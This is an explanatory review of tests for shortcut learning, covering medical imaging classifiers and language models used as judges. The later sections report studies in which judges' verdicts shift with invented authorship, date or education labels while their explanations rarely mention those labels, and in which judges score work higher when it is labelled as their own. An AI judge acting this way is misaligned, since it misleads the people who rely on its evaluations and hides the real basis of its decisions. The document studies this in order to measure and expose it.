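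A tester can also reverse the association instead of removing it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) trained models on data in which the disease and a second attribute agreed in 95% of cases. When the disease was fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and the attribute was the patient's sex, balancing the test set made little difference, but reversing the association clearly exposed the models' reliance on sex. If the tester keeps the proportions of men, women, sick and healthy patients the same and changes only how they combine, a shortcut should reduce performance roughly twice as much on the reversed set as on the balanced one. Harder cases alone would not produce that pattern.

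Matched data can also be corrected statistically. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, find that an accuracy estimate from matched data can be biased unless it is adjusted for the matching variables. Fan and colleagues propose a correction that uses the distribution of those variables in the whole population. A hospital could get that distribution from the patients that matching left out.

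### Matching in tests of newer medical models

Sharma applied matching to six recent models that turn photographs of the retina or chest X-rays into numerical features. The test removes the directions in the features that correspond to age and sex, trains a new disease classifier on the rest, and measures how much AUROC falls. AUROC fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by up to 0.09.

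Such a loss may mean that the classifier uses age as a shortcut, or that the disease changes the image in the same way as ageing does, so that removing age also removes evidence of the disease. To distinguish these, Sharma repeated the test on pairs of sick and healthy patients of similar age. Age no longer predicts the disease in these pairs, so the loss should disappear if it came from a shortcut and remain if it came from the overlap between disease and ageing. Removing any two directions can cause some loss, so Sharma subtracted the average loss caused by removing directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

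In all three chest X-ray models, a small loss for an enlarged heart remained after matching on age but disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. An auditor who matched only on age might have attributed that loss to biology. No loss in any fully matched comparison exceeded 0.005, the smallest that the test can reliably detect, and Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the original losses.

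That conclusion is less certain than the small numbers make it seem. When Sharma built a real overlap between glaucoma and age into one model's features, removing age and sex lowered performance by 0.125 on all patients but only 0.007 on matched ones, because the new classifier recovered much of the lost signal from other features. The test could therefore miss a substantial overlap. It also involves refitting, so it measures what information is available in the features rather than how a deployed classifier uses them.

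Sharma's simpler comparisons do apply to a fixed classifier. After further training on a small glaucoma data set, one model's overall AUROC stayed at about 0.83. But the AUROC gap between all eyes and age-matched eyes grew from 0.04 to about 0.10, and the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Sharma did not match on scanner or hospital, so the study did not test for the kind of cue that was so informative in New York.

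In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained versions of a model that encoded an attribute such as age more or less strongly, instead of using matching. They then checked whether unfairness between groups changed with the strength of the encoding. In some cases it did not, so something other than a shortcut was responsible.

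### Counting the same evidence twice

Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fracture-detection network working alone can benefit from using a patient's age and symptoms. They object to this when a radiologist combines the network's score with the patient's history, because the score may already reflect that history.

Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the network triples its estimate of those odds because the image shows that the patient fell. A radiologist who treats the fall and the network's estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by nine, when the correct factor is three.

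Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a radiologist with naive Bayes, a formula that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Combining the network's score with the patient traits gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and traits together. Adding the process variables raised these to 0.90 and 0.91. The network still helped, since the records alone scored 0.79 without the process variables and 0.87 with them.

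The losses look small partly because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If double counting raised the estimated risk from 30% to 60% for everyone in a group, the ranking within that group would not change, but doctors might order many unnecessary scans. Badgeley and colleagues recommend models that take the patient's data as an explicit input and report separately how much the image and the records contribute. A radiologist could then discount what they already know.

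### Cues that nobody has named

Shuffling and matching both require someone to identify the cue first. If Badgeley and colleagues had considered only age and sex, their tests would not have shown that the network relied on a shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation tools can reveal a cue to someone who isn't looking for it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the cues.

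They then compared three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for user-defined concepts, and lists of the most influential training images. The heat maps marked the tag when it was present, but they also tended to mark it for normal models that ignored it. On images without the tag, they did not clearly show that anything was wrong with a model that relied on it. Concept scores revealed the tag and stripes only if the user thought to test for them. Neither approach detected the blur reliably, even when the user knew about it.

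Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating of the model that relied on a shortcut cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made these participants more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only participants shown concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

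*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective.

Newer methods require the tester to know less. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which finds where in an image a cue lies even if people can't see it. OSCAR compares heat maps from the model under test, a model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict an attribute such as sex. For each model, it ranks the regions of the image by importance. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than would be expected from how both resemble the balanced model's, the tested model probably uses sex as a cue.

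On chest X-rays, this similarity was high (correlations of 0.76 to 0.92) when sex and disease agreed in 99.5% of the training images, and it fell as Achara and colleagues added images where the two disagreed. How well sex could be predicted from a model's internal features was a much poorer guide to whether the model relied on it. In one design, the AUROC for predicting sex was 0.92 for the biased models and 0.91 for the balanced ones, so finding a cue in a network's features doesn't show that the network relies on it.

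OSCAR still needs labels for the attribute, so it can locate only cues that someone already suspects. Locating a cue also helps less when the cue is spread across the image. In photographs of faces, weakening the regions that OSCAR identified raised one model's accuracy on its worst group from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, the same correction raised one model's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30% and slightly harmed a second model.

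*S²COPE* (2026) comes closer to discovering shortcut cues unaided. From 29,967 images of skin lesions, it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without being given any information about the coloured patches that often appear beside harmless lesions. Its developers did use labels for the patches to choose which groups of descriptions to filter on. The filter found 83% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it selected contained one. After the classifier was retrained on the filtered data, adding a patch to a correctly classified image of a malignant lesion still caused an error 60% of the time, down from 75%.

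*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents for part of the judgement. The agents inspect features that a network has learned from chest X-rays and score each one from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue, such as a drain, a wire or text on the image). They judge only the structures marked in each picture, so they can recognise a drain but probably not the overall contrast of a particular scanner.

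## Labels and wording that sway language models used as judges

The agents that scored X-ray features are one example of language models evaluating the work of other systems. In a common setup, a model known as a *judge* receives a question and two answers, picks the better answer and gives a short reason. The prompt may also state who wrote each answer, or when. If the judge is supposed to compare the answers on their merits, that statement shouldn't decide the verdict. This cue is easy to test because it is in a separate sentence, so a tester can move it without changing the answers. That isn't possible with a patient's age or a scanner's contrast.

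### Two labels that trade places

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They invented labels, unrelated to the real authors, that described the source of a text (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown), its date (1950 or 2025), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

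1. Give the first text one label and the second text the other. For example, the first is from 2025 and the second from 1950.
2. Record which text the judge picks.
3. Exchange the labels, leave the texts where they are, and ask again.
4. Over all pairs, subtract the share in which the judge picks the first text under the exchanged labels from the share under the original ones.
5. Count how many of the judge's explanations mention the label.

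With two texts, the labels can be rearranged in only one way, so this swap is the smallest possible joint permutation. Each text is a case, and the whole statement about it is the cue group, whose words move together. The texts keep their positions, so a judge's general preference for the first text cancels out in step 4. Marioriyad and colleagues also set the models to always give their most likely output, which largely rules out random variation as the cause of a changed verdict.

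The table shows the results for stories. The three middle columns give the net shift towards the first label named, in percentage points.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
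| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

All six judges also favoured texts with an older author. The shifts for gender and ethnicity were small and went in different directions.

The judges' explanations did not reliably show which labels affected their choices. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date of a story, although the date shifted its choices by 71 points. On the Reddit questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but ethnicity produced a net shift of only 3 points in its choices.

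Some labels may be relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, so the date alone gives a judge some reason to prefer the newer of two answers. Dates shifted five of the six judges more on the Reddit questions than on stories. GPT-4o, for instance, shifted by 30 points on the questions and 16 on stories. The preference for recent stories is better evidence of a shortcut, because a story doesn't go out of date in the same way.

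### Net shifts and changed verdicts

Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the net difference from step 4. If a judge follows the "male" label in 13 pairs and the "female" label in 7, 20 verdicts change but the net shift is only 6. Opposite effects can cancel here, as they can in a reliance score, so a net shift near zero doesn't show that gender labels had no effect.

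The missing counts also make the smaller shifts hard to assess. A shift of 6 points in the tables could come from six changed verdicts that all went in the same direction, or from 20 that split 13 to 7. If the label had no systematic effect and each changed verdict was equally likely to go either way, the first result would occur about 3% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as the second would occur about 26% of the time.

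Marioriyad and colleagues' test only partly resembles permutation importance, and they don't call it that. Reliance, as the formula at the start defines it, is a rise in loss, while the label swap measures a change in output and needs no correct answers. A net shift can still be converted into reliance if one label always accompanies the better text in the data. Suppose that label is "educated". Before the labels are randomly reassigned, the judge is always right where it follows the "educated" label and always wrong where it follows the "uneducated" one. Afterwards, it is right half the time in both cases. Accuracy therefore falls by half the net shift, or 37 points for Qwen3 on stories.

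If the label were unrelated to quality, shuffling it would destroy no information, so the same judge's measured reliance would be zero even though the label would still determine at least 74% of its verdicts. The share of changed verdicts is therefore more useful than the rise in loss for labels that should never matter.

### What has to move as a unit in text

The tester has to move a whole statement because single words make sense only in combination. Exchanging individual words between "written by a human expert in the field" and "generated by a large language model" could produce "written by a large expert in the model", and the garbled sentence itself might change the verdict. The cue group therefore has to be either a field that the tester can remove or replace, such as a statement about the author, or a passage that the tester rewrites. Cues such as a confident tone require rewriting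 because they run through the whole answer. As with filling the hole in a photograph, the new passage may differ from the old one in more than the cue.

Even a grammatical label can contradict the text it describes. An answer about smartphones can't date from 1950, and a language model is unlikely to have written an answer full of typing errors and childhood memories. Such mismatched pairs are off-manifold inputs in text form. A judge might ignore an obviously false date or mark the answer down because of the mismatch, but neither reaction shows how it treats a plausible date. Marioriyad and colleagues filtered out Reddit answers that were off-topic or cut short, but not those that a label might contradict. A tester could avoid the problem by swapping labels only between texts that either label could describe.

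A label can also affect the verdict just by being present. To check for this, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked judges to compare two summaries of the same document, one from a language model and one from an older program that copies out key sentences. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with true labels, with reversed labels, or with a placebo, a credible-looking badge that gave no information about the summary. The placebo serves the same purpose as the same-class backgrounds in the image tests. The study also includes pairs of effectively identical summaries, for which the right verdict is a tie.

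Tapwal and colleagues found substantial effects from both the placebo and the labels, including in how the judges justified their verdicts. Part of the effect in a simple comparison of labelled and unlabelled answers may therefore come from the presence of a label rather than its meaning. The swap largely avoids this problem because both of its conditions have two labels. Judges became much more stable when they had to write down evidence for each criterion and then score only from those notes.

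### How the wording of a cue changes its effect

A test of whether a judge defers to experts has to use particular words to signal expertise, and the result may apply only to those words. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how much this matters, though they studied models that answer questions about pictures, not judges. They asked the models whether an object was in a photograph, after pasting text onto the photograph that contradicted what it showed. As a control, they pasted text that agreed with the photograph. They calculated reliance as the error with the misleading text minus the error with the control, which largely cancelled out any harm from covering part of the picture.

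Mohammad and Younis wrote the denial in four ways: a short phrase in bold type, a sentence on a red banner, a sentence in a plain box, and a bare label like "dog: absent". The bare label had the weakest effect on most models, and full sentences misled many more of them. They then tried a fifth version, with new wording in a new position. For six models, it changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as results from a single one of the four versions had predicted. Testing with only the bare label would have made these models look much more robust than they were.

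Mohammad and Younis used the reliance scores to predict which models would do unusually badly on which sets of test questions. Averaging over all four versions gave better predictions than using a single version. The correlation between predicted and actual errors rose from 0.37 to 0.64 on one collection of photographs and from 0.53 to 0.76 on another.

Averaging helps only if all the versions express the same cue. In a second experiment, models had to say whether an object was present in a photograph where a real sticker showed the name of that object, which was absent. Mohammad and Younis measured how much each model relied on such names by pasting them onto other pictures. This reliance predicted which models the stickers would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 30 models. Reliance on text that denied an object had a correlation of −0.50 with the same outcome, so models that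 relied more on denials tended to be misled less by the stickers. The two cues are easy to treat as one because both are misleading text in a picture.

Reliance measured with yes-or-no questions was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with reliance measured by having the models name the object in their own words. If judges behave similarly, a label's effect when they choose between two answers may be a poor predictor of its effect when they score one answer at a time.

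### Adding a cue and taking it away

A shuffle takes the cue from some cases and gives it to others, then averages the results. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) tested removing and adding cues separately and found that the two changes can produce very different results for the same model. The task was to decide whether a caption was sarcastic about its image. The suspected cues were words such as "lol" and "ironic", features of social media style such as hashtags, and references to text in the image. They removed these cues from sarcastic captions and added them to captions that simply belonged to a different image. Neither change should have affected the correct answer.

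The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The original accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | Cue removed from sarcastic captions | Cue added to mismatched captions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 2.0 (90.2%) | 52.4 (85.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.7 (19.3%) | 18.2 (99.3%) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.7 (9.1%) | 6.2 (98.0%) |
| Idefics2-8B | 8.4 (14.6%) | 0.9 (96.7%) |

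Removing the cues suggests that LLaVA hardly uses them, while adding them suggests that it depends on them heavily, but both results can be correct. A sarcastic caption without its hashtag still has other features of a social media post, which were so distinctive that a classifier that read only the captions sorted 99.6% of them correctly. As with the two near-identical groups of inputs, removing one copy of a signal does little if others remain. The mismatched captions are neutral descriptions written by another model, so an added cue has no competing signal of the same kind.

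A shuffle would combine the two results. Suppose that half the captions are sarcastic and have the cue, and the other half are mismatched and lack it. After the shuffle, half of each group has the cue. LLaVA would lose 1.0 point on the sarcastic captions and 26.2 points on the mismatched ones, for an overall reliance of 13.6 points. That figure is a fair average, but it doesn't show that nearly all the errors come from adding the cue.

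The small drops for InternVL and Idefics2 do not show that the models are robust. Both answered "not sarcastic" to nearly every sarcastic or mismatched caption, so their accuracy on sarcastic captions was already too low for removing a cue to reduce it much. On mismatched captions, "not sarcastic" was correct, and the added cues were too weak to change the models' answers. The label swap can also miss an effect, because a judge that always picks the first answer would have a shift of zero for every label. In both cases, the model's probabilities could reveal an effect that does not change its answers.

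Some of LLaVA's large drop may also come from the wording of the added cues. Its accuracy on mismatched captions fell to 9.4% when the added words referred to text that the image didn't contain. The model may have failed to check a false statement rather than followed a learned association with sarcasm. The other two kinds of cue don't have this problem, and they still lowered its accuracy to 40.4% and 50.7%. Three people checked 150 of the altered captions and found that the correct label was unchanged in 94% of them.

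The average of 2.0 for removal is less certain than it looks because it gives equal weight to three kinds of caption whose numbers differ widely. Only 19 sarcastic captions contained an explicit word such as "ironic", while 638 had a feature of style and 506 referred to text in the image. After the change, LLaVA was right on 94.7% of the 19 captions, but on 85.9% and 84.0% of the two larger sets.

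### Screening on real counterexamples

Rewriting text is slow and can introduce errors, so it makes sense to look first for real examples where the cue and the correct answer already disagree. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built this check into a five-step automated search for shortcuts. They tested two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, so a classifier could rely on it without working out what the sentences mean.

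1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, provided the association also appears in a second part of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, the program finds real examples that have the pattern but not the label it usually accompanies. If the classifier gives the usual label more often on these than on examples without the pattern, the pattern passes the screen.
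4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and a language model from a different developer checks the meaning. Failed attempts go back for another try.
5. The program measures how much the classifier's probability for the usual label falls. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum (3 percentage points in this task).

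Step 3 uses only texts that people wrote, just as a matched test set uses only real patients, and it has the same limitation. Sentences that contain "never" but don't contradict their partner may be harder to classify for other reasons. Steps 4 and 5 check for this by comparing each example with a rewritten version of itself.

Ten patterns from this data passed the statistical test in step 2. The later steps confirmed nine of them as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of its usual label about tenfold in the data, but neither classifier depended on it by this measure. A strong association in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a cue, but does not show that it does.

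Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that the correct label was unchanged in 94. The effects measured for individual patterns are less reliable than the overall finding because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once. In those cases, the fall in probability is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributed.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on classifying reviews as positive or negative. It found no shortcuts among 13 patterns, most of them words that express an opinion. They regard this as correct, since the task is about such words. But the method itself may partly explain the result. A rewrite that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other words of praise. The classifier can use those instead, so the test can show that it didn't need "wonderful" but not that it ignored the word.

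The same approach would suit judges. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a collection of good and bad answers for testing models that score answers. In some parts, length and formatting were associated with the worse answer, and in the safety part, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side. They didn't test any judge on these patterns. The next step would be to find pairs in which the longer or more apologetic answer breaks the usual pattern, and see whether a judge gets those pairs wrong unusually often.

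Like the studies of pasted text and sarcasm, this one doesn't call its test permutation importance. All three insert, delete or rewrite a cue, whereas a shuffle gives each case the cue from another case. The cue may therefore be more or less common in the altered data than in the real data. Their scores measure the effect of a particular change. To get the average loss under a shuffle, a tester has to weight those effects by how often the shuffle would cause each change.

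### Labels on more recent models

The judges in the label swap were already old when the study appeared, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ten newer models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. These included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which all date from the first half of 2026. They labeled the work as either the judge's own or another language model's.

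Chae and colleagues chose material that couldn't easily contradict such a label. Each model picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the judges scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Because every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences, writing style couldn't reveal which model had made it. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that it had scored about equally without labels. They then showed each selection with both labels.

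All ten judges gave selections higher scores when they were labeled as the judge's own, by 0.43 points on average. Who had actually made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points. The table shows how four of the judges' scores with labels differed from their scores without labels.

| Judge | "Your own" label | "Another model" label | Gap between the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
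| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |

The gap is the most dependable figure because both labels apply to the same selections. The first two columns compare a labelled prompt with an unlabelled one. Without a placebo, the effect of having any label could account for part of the apparent contrast between Claude rewarding its own work and GPT-5.5 penalising the work of others.

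Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 85 pairs of research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Averaging all the criteria would have hidden these opposite effects.

Developers have begun to run such tests themselves. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview included a self-preference evaluation, which, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that report, measured whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the smaller model Haiku 4.5. Because this test and the one by Chae and colleagues concern only whether the judge is the author, they don't show whether recent models still favour texts with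 labels such as "educated" or "2025", which had some of the largest effects on the older judges.
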